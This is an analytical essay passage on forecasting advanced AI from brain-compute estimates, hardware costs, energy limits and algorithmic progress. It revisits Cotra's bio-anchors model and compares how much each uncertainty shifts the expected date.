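| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Power | Electricity per hour | Renting H100s, per hour | Renting B200s, per hour |
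|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 watts | $0.001 | $0.03 | $0.04 |
| 10^15 | 1 kilowatt | $0.10 | $2.80 | $4.20 |
| 10^17 | 100 kilowatts | $10 | $280 | $420 |
| 10^20 | 100 megawatts | $10,000 | $280,000 | $420,000 |

The rents assume that the chips run at their rated speed. If the chips ran at half that speed, the rents would double. The smallest estimate is less than one chip can provide, so its rent is for a share of a chip.

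Estimates of the brain's efficiency advantage over computer hardware depend on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead of current hardware, which, for a 20-watt brain, amounts to assuming that it performs between 6 × 10^14 and 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP/s, a computer could already match it using less power.

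An H100 now costs slightly more to rent than the $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023, and EconoTimes reports a median advertised price of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters of chips as hard to rent. The B200 costs more than the H100 for each 16-bit operation, partly because it has more memory and is especially fast at lower precision.

Buying chips has been cheaper than renting them. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used for five years costs about 60 cents an hour, plus 7 cents for electricity. That 67 cents is far below the $2.74 rental price, though it leaves out servers, networks and buildings. A company that designs its own chips pays even less. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, because Google pays what the chip costs to make rather than Nvidia's price.

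The 49% trend is therefore an average over very different buyers, and it has been uneven. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then about doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB200, took over. With only three years of data, Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year, at which a hundredfold improvement would take nine to fifteen years. Cotra's assumption that prices halve every two and a half years equals 32% a year, a little below that range. A longer comparison supports a faster pace than Cotra's, since the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016.

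### Memory and sparse computation

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and fetching them takes a lot of energy. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules for fetching a single bit from a chip's main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it.

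It also takes time. Byrnes's gaming card, the RTX 4090, has a rated speed of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s but can read only about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. Suppose it runs a network whose connections each take up one byte. For each input, it reads every connection once and does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition:

**10^12 × 2 = 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s**

That is about 2% of the card's rated speed. If the card handles 40 inputs together, it can use each connection 40 times per read and get close to its rating. AI companies do this by serving many users at once. Multiplying two large dense matrices (tables of numbers with few zeros) is also fast because each number gets used many times.

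Memory capacity is a separate limit, and it is why Cannell estimates that a brain-sized network would need a thousand cards. He points out that the cards needed to hold one such network can also do enough arithmetic to run about a thousand copies of it. At H100 prices, the cluster would cost about $2,700 an hour, or $2.70 an hour per copy, but a developer would need all thousand cards to run even one copy.

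These limits are the basis of Cannell's objection to Byrnes's claim that one gaming card is probably enough. Cannell accepts that about 10^14 spikes cross synapses each second. But the brain's activity is sparse, meaning that most possible connections don't exist and most of the real ones are silent at any moment. A graphics card is fast only on dense arithmetic, so it would have to fill in the gaps with zeros. Cannell estimates that this turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 entries, which the card would have to update 100 times a second:

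**10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s**

That is about a thousand times what the card can do. A program could instead skip the zeros and handle only the active synapses, but it would then need to read about one byte per operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, which would take the memory bandwidth of 100 cards.

Byrnes answers that a program needn't copy the brain's layout. Where the brain represents something with a scattered set of active neurons, a computer could use a serial number. A hundred neighbouring neurons might do one job that a programmer could write as a single step. Byrnes also guesses that running GPT-3 twice takes a tenth as many operations as the language areas of the cortex perform in 0.3 seconds, for a roughly similar amount of useful thinking. On that comparison, the brain doesn't get more out of each operation than a dense network does.

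Cannell is right about the hardware. His argument is strong against plans to simulate synapses one by one but weaker against AI in general, because developers choose designs that suit their chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, is also sparse, but it switches whole blocks of parameters on and off, and the arithmetic inside each block is dense.

Byrnes's single card, however, must reuse the data it reads. It can read the 10 gigabytes of knowledge in his estimate 100 times a second, but to perform 10^14 operations in that second, it must use each byte about 100 times per read. This reuse is consistent with his guess that the brain stores the same facts in many synapses. If the brain holds 10^14 separate numbers and uses each rarely, one card is far from enough.

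### How close the brain is to the physical limit

The dispute between Cannell and Yudkowsky is about energy. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky argues that biology computes inefficiently because, after a spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He concludes that the brain is "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit". He grants that the enzyme that makes ATP may be close to perfect, but notes that it is over 1.5 billion years old and that every part of an animal's metabolism depends on it.

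Cannell puts the brain within about a factor of ten of what is practical. He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by how many ions cross a membrane. Ions move partly at random, and the random variation is about the square root of their number. Distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number therefore takes about 256 × 256, or 65,000, ions. Each needs about 1.6 × 10^-20 joules if it is to move in the right direction reasonably often:

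**65,000 × 1.6 × 10^-20 ≈ 10^-15 joules per multiplication**

The brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt to perform 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second. Cannell adds about 1 watt for sending signals along roughly a million kilometres of nerve fibre. He takes the brain's actual consumption to be about 10 watts, which is not far above the sum of these two figures.

The two estimates differ mainly because they measure the brain against different operations. Yudkowsky uses Landauer's limit, the 3 × 10^-21 joules it takes to erase one bit. Cannell uses a multiplication done with noisy parts, which he calculates takes about 300,000 times as much energy. That is more than enough to explain why one estimate is a factor of ten and the other a factor of half a million.

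Researchers disagree about whether a multiplication needs as much energy as Cannell estimates. Carlsmith's figure of about 500 erased bits per 8-bit multiplication gives a minimum of 1.5 × 10^-18 joules, nearly 700 times lower than Cannell's, but this assumes perfect switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy. Cannell's figure would then be 7 to 70 times too high, before counting the energy used by the wires.

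Cannell's estimate of the energy needed to send data through wires is also disputed. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, argues that the brain is far from the limits he describes. His model assumes that moving a bit takes a fixed amount of energy per nanometre, and he defends it by noting that it predicts the measured electrical properties of ordinary wires. One reader responded that a standard 10-gigabit Ethernet link sends data through 100 metres of copper using 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is at most a tenth of the energy per bit per nanometre that Cannell gives for reliable signals. This shows that his figure isn't a law of physics, though a thick network cable is a poor model for the tiny wires inside a chip.

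Cannell's estimate is therefore best read as a limit for machines built roughly like brains or today's chips, and for those it holds up fairly well. It doesn't limit how few multiplications a mind could need. Yudkowsky's larger claim, that AI could need much less computation than the brain, doesn't depend on who is right about the ions.

### How far conventional chips can improve

Conventional chips use CMOS, a standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate the lowest energy such a chip could use for one FLOP by adding two costs:

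**energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (energy per wire × wires)**

They assume 30 to 3,000 transistor switches for each 4-bit operation, and about as many wires to charge. The energy to charge a wire rises with its length and with the square of the voltage, so shrinking the transistors and lowering the voltage both reduce energy use. But at very low voltages, a transistor's "on" and "off" states become too similar to distinguish reliably, and they don't expect practical chips to go below about 0.1 volts.

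Their middle estimate for the most efficient possible chip is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits, or 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. That is about 200 times more efficient than an H100, and they give even odds that progress will stop before reaching that level. Their summary of the paper puts the remaining improvement at 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency grew 40% a year from 2023, it would reach 200 times the H100's level in about 2039.

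Their rule for precision gives about 8.5 × 10^-16 joules for an 8-bit operation on the best possible chip. This is almost exactly Cannell's minimum for a synapse, although they added up transistors and wires while he counted ions. At that efficiency, a computer could do 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, on less than one watt. If that estimate is right, ordinary chips could eventually use less power than the brain.

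*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic floor for CMOS, around 0.1 picojoules per operation. That is only about seven times better than the H100's 0.7, and the 40% trend would reach it before 2030. The paper cites Ho and colleagues for this figure, but their estimate for 16-bit arithmetic is about 30 times lower. The 0.1 figure is close to the 0.15 picojoules they list for a single operation in existing circuits, so it looks more like a description of present arithmetic than a limit on future chips.

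The limit also applies only to conventional designs. Ho and colleagues exclude chips that compute inside their memory, analog and optical chips, and reversible designs, which recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat.

### Whether energy limits the date

Even the high power figure from 2020, 200 kilowatts, is affordable. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $20 an hour, less than the $25 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for an hour of human-level work. Byrnes makes the same point with a hypothetical chip that uses a thousand times as much energy as a brain. Its electricity would cost $2 an hour, and he doubts that anyone would care.

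Chips cost far more than the power they use. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. Electricity's share of the total cost will grow if chips keep getting cheaper faster than they get more efficient, and in the long run the price of energy would set a minimum price for computation. That minimum would limit how cheap AI can become, but it is some way off.

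At most estimates, the energy needed for training isn't much of an obstacle either. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing would cost $28,000 in electricity. The 10^29 FLOP implied by a brain of 10^20 FLOP/s would cost $2.8 billion, which the largest companies could afford. Physical limits are even less of a constraint. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues to cap the world's computing at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, and even the low end of that estimate's range is 8 × 10^34.

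Stiefel and Coggan (2023) take the opposite view. Their paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, not just one person, while using energy far less efficiently than human brains do. The strength of this argument depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, matching a million brains would take 1 gigawatt, about as much as one very large data center uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that such a data center takes about two years to build. At 10^20 FLOP/s per brain, matching a million brains would take 100 terawatts, about six times the world's entire energy use.

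Power supply therefore limits the number of AIs more than the date of the first one. AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If all of that power went to computation, it could run the equivalent of 30 million brains if each requires 10^15 FLOP/s, but only 300 if each requires 10^20. The real numbers would be lower because the processors use only about 40% of the power.

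Cannell puts more weight on energy than most, but he doesn't think it is delaying the first AGI either. He thinks the main obstacle is knowledge. He thinks energy matters more afterwards, because if the brain is already close to the practical limit of energy efficiency, chips that match it will have little room left to improve.

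## Which uncertainty moves the date most

Estimates of the brain's computation run from 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s, a factor of a hundred million. How many years that factor is worth depends on how fast the supply of compute grows:

**shift in years = error in orders of magnitude ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude**

The table shows how long it takes to cover those eight orders of magnitude at three growth rates. The two faster rates are for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year.

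| What grows | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cover eight orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar, if prices halve every 2.5 years | 1.3x | 0.12 | 66 |
| Effective compute, as Cotra's model had it | 3.6x | 0.56 | 14 |
| Effective compute, as it turned out | 10.7x | 1.03 | 8 |

The lowest and highest brain estimates give dates most of a lifetime apart if computing grows only because prices fall, but eight years apart if it grows 10.7x a year. So whether Kurzweil is right that errors about the brain hardly matter depends on how fast computing grows.

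An error in the assumed growth rate makes a forecast less accurate every year, while the effect of an error in the brain estimate stays constant. The two faster growth rates differ by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, so choosing the wrong one causes an error of a factor of about 230 after five years. After 17 years the error reaches eight orders of magnitude, which equals the full range of disagreement about the brain's compute.

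### How Cotra's growth rates turned out

Cotra published her growth assumptions in 2020, so we can check them. Astral Codex Ten checks them using a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared earlier forecasts with data from Epoch AI. In the row for physical compute, the forecast is the total forecast divided by the forecast for algorithms.

| | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Error in orders of magnitude per year |
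|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8x | 3.6x | 0.11 |
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x | 0.36 |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x | 0.47 |

Physical compute alone grew as fast as Cotra had expected effective compute to grow. Her forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but she didn't account for developers training their models for longer. About three quarters of her error came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

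If the error in her growth rate had continued from 2020 until her median date of 2052, it would have added up to 15 orders of magnitude, more than the 13 between her lowest and highest anchors. The growth rate therefore mattered more than the anchors, on which critics spent much of their effort.

The 3.6x also makes her longer-term forecast look better than it was, because the growth rates she assumed after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, so the actual rate may have been higher than 10.7x.

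Crox's main subject was a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's work to include AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's model put AI that could automate the whole economy at around 2040. Astral Codex Ten attributes the revised date of 2030 to better growth rates, but Crox changed two things:

- Faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034.
- A lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Crox estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and so cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.
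- Both changes together moved it to late 2028, and Crox's final average of 2030 allows for growth slowing down.

The second change, which cut the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, fits the rule well. At the old growth rate of 2.5x a year, a cut of that size should move the date by about nine years, and Crox's model gave eight. The change in the requirement moved the date slightly more than the change in growth rates did, which complicates the claim that growth rates explain the whole mistake. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence.

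### One study of image classifiers

Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x a year.

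She then assumed slower progress, with a halving time of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like image classification but could not yet measure progress towards transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment made the forecast worse. It caused roughly 30% of her error about algorithms, and the study caused the other 70%.

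Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of task makes algorithmic progress look slow. Matching a 2012 classifier was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the compute savings. Progress on harder tasks can be ten times faster. Christiano's chess comparison shows the same thing, since old programs could barely reach the 2015 standard however much compute they used.

Estimates of progress also depend on how researchers measure it, even on the same task. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later study by Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given performance on the same image collection halved every nine months, a 2.5x reduction per year. Its 95% interval ran from 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16-month figure. Cotra could have read her evidence as supporting anything from slow progress to nearly the rate that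 followed.

She wrote that, of the four main parts of her model, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist quoted this admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. nostalgebraist's main objection was that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue indefinitely. According to Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that nobody has examined closely.

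Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, even though it gave compute requirements a wide range. He thought each rate should also have been a range, and that the range should have been able to change over time.

Suppose advanced AI needs eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have. Growth of 3.6x a year adds 5.6 orders in ten years, so a model that fixes growth at that rate gives no chance of advanced AI within the decade. Growth of 10.7x a year adds 10.3 orders. A forecaster who thought the faster rate had a 20% chance of being right would have to give a 20% chance of having enough compute within ten years.

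Hobbhahn's version of the model moved the median from 2052 to 2036. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which is about the unadjusted rate from Hernandez and Brown and still much slower than 3x a year. He also gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and assumed that AI would need less computation per second, so the 16-year shift isn't due to algorithms alone. By the end of 2023, his median was 2030 or earlier.

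### What counts as algorithmic progress

The 3.0x that replaced Cotra's figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which looked at 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

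Estimates based on newer models are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. For each level of ability, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that level, and it estimates that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

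This method can go badly wrong with so few models. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would be more than 200 million-fold in a year. Ho guesses that the real rate is about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2x and 50x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x.

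Catching up with an ability that already exists is also different from reaching a new one. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation therefore makes measured progress look faster without bringing a new ability closer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, and that growing compute is the main cause of advances at the frontier. A compute floor concerns an ability that no AI has yet, so high estimates of catch-up progress are a poor guide to how fast developers will reach that ability.

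More fundamentally, algorithms may not improve separately from compute. Ho's 2024 analysis implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by removing modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes included, the total was less than a factor of 100.

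They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending that trend to 2023 levels of compute gave an advantage of several hundredfold. Combined with the other improvements, the total gain was 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

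On this account, much of the apparently steady invention was developers using more compute with a few good ideas. Even the measured rate of improvement depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large modern transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve when compared with ordinary transformers.

Their largest network had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. Ho also points out that models improved a lot during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by better use of scale. A comparison by Patel and Han for the Dwarkesh Podcast also supports the data explanation. They tested changes in model design between 2019 and 2025 separately from changes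 in training text, and on the simplest reading of their result, most of the improvement in pretraining came from the text.

If Gundlach and colleagues are even partly right, a forecaster can't just multiply the gains from compute by the gains from algorithms. In the main model of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), better algorithms raise ability by the same amount whether developers have a lot of compute or a little. If the gain instead depends on having a lot of compute, slower growth in compute also slows the gain from algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to use them.

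### The floor needed to exclude 2030

A floor excludes AI by a given date only if it is higher than the effective compute developers could have by then:

**floor > largest training run now × (yearly growth)^years**

If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, still the largest run known to Epoch AI, is the level at the end of 2026, four years of growth at 10.7x give:

**5 × 10^26 × 10.7^4 ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP**

Only a training-compute floor above 7 × 10^30 FLOP would rule out advanced AI by the end of 2030. A floor of 10^29 FLOP would rule it out in 2027 and 2028 but not in later years. If a company has already trained a model with more compute than Grok 4, the floor needed to rule out a given date rises in proportion. Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos would double that floor.

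The figure of 7 × 10^30 FLOP assumes 2026 methods. If a human upbringing lasts 10^9 seconds, e × B would have to exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to rule out 2030. If AI needs exactly as much computation as the brain (e = 1), the brain itself would have to exceed that rate, and Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than even 10^21 FLOP/s. If the brain computes at 10^15 FLOP/s, e would have to exceed seven million, meaning that AI would need more than seven million times as much computation as a person does while growing up.

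The next table shows when effective compute would pass the brain-based totals, if AI needs all of the brain's computation. The slower rates apply if spending stalls, a case described below.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Training total (FLOP) | At 10.7x a year | At 4.5x | At 2.25x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 or less | 10^26 or less | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| 10^20 | 10^29 | Early 2029 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |
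| 10^21 | 10^30 | Early 2030 | Early 2032 | 2036 |

If these totals are minimums for any method, better algorithms don't help, and the totals should be compared with physical compute alone. Physical compute reaches only 8 × 10^28 FLOP after four years of growth at 3.6x a year, so a floor of 10^29 FLOP would barely exclude arrival by 2030. This argument requires a brain estimate of at least 10^20 FLOP/s and a much stronger premise, that nobody will find a method that needs less compute than the brain uses.

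Cotra's anchors need a different conversion because they assume 2020 methods. If algorithms have improved by 3x a year since then, one FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 700 did in 2020. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2026 methods is then equivalent to about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is well above Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28, although the raw number is below it. By the end of 2030, developers would have the equivalent of 5 × 10^33 FLOP, which is more than her short-horizon and genome anchors but less than her medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34. Someone who trusts the medium-horizon anchor can therefore still argue against advanced AI by 2030, but at the same rate of growth, effective compute would pass that anchor about a year later.

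### If spending or power runs short

Several groups expect fast growth to continue for now. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year, with hardware contributing 1.5x, investment 2.5x and algorithms the rest. But the physical part of that growth requires many more chips. Performing 8 × 10^28 FLOP in four months would take about 21 million H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, and training for a whole year would still take about seven million. The largest data center Epoch AI knows of has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million by January 2028.

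Money may be the first limit on the growth of compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has reached nearly $40 billion a year and is growing 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Four more years at that pace would take it to $10 trillion a year, while Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year. A developer can grow its compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

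The table starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in every case. If spending stalls, compute still grows by about 1.5x a year because chips get cheaper. A limit on power would have nearly the same effect, since the energy efficiency of chips improves by about 1.4x a year. The last row assumes that algorithmic progress falls to an illustrative 1.5x a year because developers have less new compute to use it with, as Gundlach and colleagues warn could happen.

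| Case | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | After four years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest compute trend and Ho's best guess for software | 5x | 10x | 50x | 3 × 10^33 |
| Rates from Crox's report card | 3.6x | 3x | 10.7x | 7 × 10^30 |
| Training compute grows with chip sales | 2.5x | 3x | 7.5x | 2 × 10^30 |
| Spending stalls | 1.5x | 3x | 4.5x | 2 × 10^29 |
| Spending stalls and algorithms slow | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2.25x | 10^28 |

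A compute floor rules out advanced AI by 2030 only if it is high enough to do so in the faster growth cases, not just if growth slows down. In the fastest case, the floor would have to be above 3 × 10^33. That case may well be too fast, because Ho's 10x could include savings that only help developers catch up. But it is hard to call it impossible when his interval for software alone goes up to 50x.

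If spending stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly, that would delay advanced AI more than most discoveries about the brain would. Advanced AI that needed at least 10^29 FLOP then couldn't arrive before mid-2033. The slowdown wouldn't rule out an AI that needs no more compute than developers already have.

### The uncertainties compared

The table converts each uncertainty into orders of magnitude. The ranges aren't equally likely, since some are statistical intervals and others span the views of people who disagree.

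| Input | Range | Effect after four years | Effect after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain's computation that AI needs | 0.01 to ten million | 9 orders | 9 orders |
| Level of detail in the brain estimate | 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s | 8 orders | 8 orders |
| Algorithmic progress | 2x to 50x a year | 6 orders | 14 orders |
| Spending | No growth to 3.5x a year | 2 orders | 5 orders |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.36x to 1.66x a year | 0.3 orders | 0.9 orders |

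Uncertainty about whether AI needs as much computation as the brain moves near-term dates most. Estimates range from Yudkowsky's view that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient to Cotra's short-horizon anchor. If AI needs far less computation than the brain, nothing about the brain limits the date, an effect that can't be shown in the table.

The next largest uncertainty is the level of brain detail that matters, which spans eight orders of magnitude. Better counts of synapses or spikes might eliminate one of those orders, narrowing the range of dates by about a year if compute grows 10.7x per year.

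Algorithmic progress ranks third over four years but overtakes the brain estimate after about six. It isn't independent of the first row, the share of the brain's computation that AI needs now, because better algorithms reduce that share. The rate of reduction matters more over longer periods, which is why Cotra's mistake about algorithms had such a large effect on a thirty-year forecast.

Spending has a smaller range and is easier to observe, since companies have to order chips and build data centers years before they can use them. Hardware efficiency matters least, because the slow and fast estimates differ by less than a factor of ten even over ten years.

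This ranking depends on growth staying fast. At 10.7x a year, the full range of brain estimates shifts the date by eight years, but at 2.25x it would shift it by 23. If the AI boom ended, neuroscience would become much more useful for forecasting.
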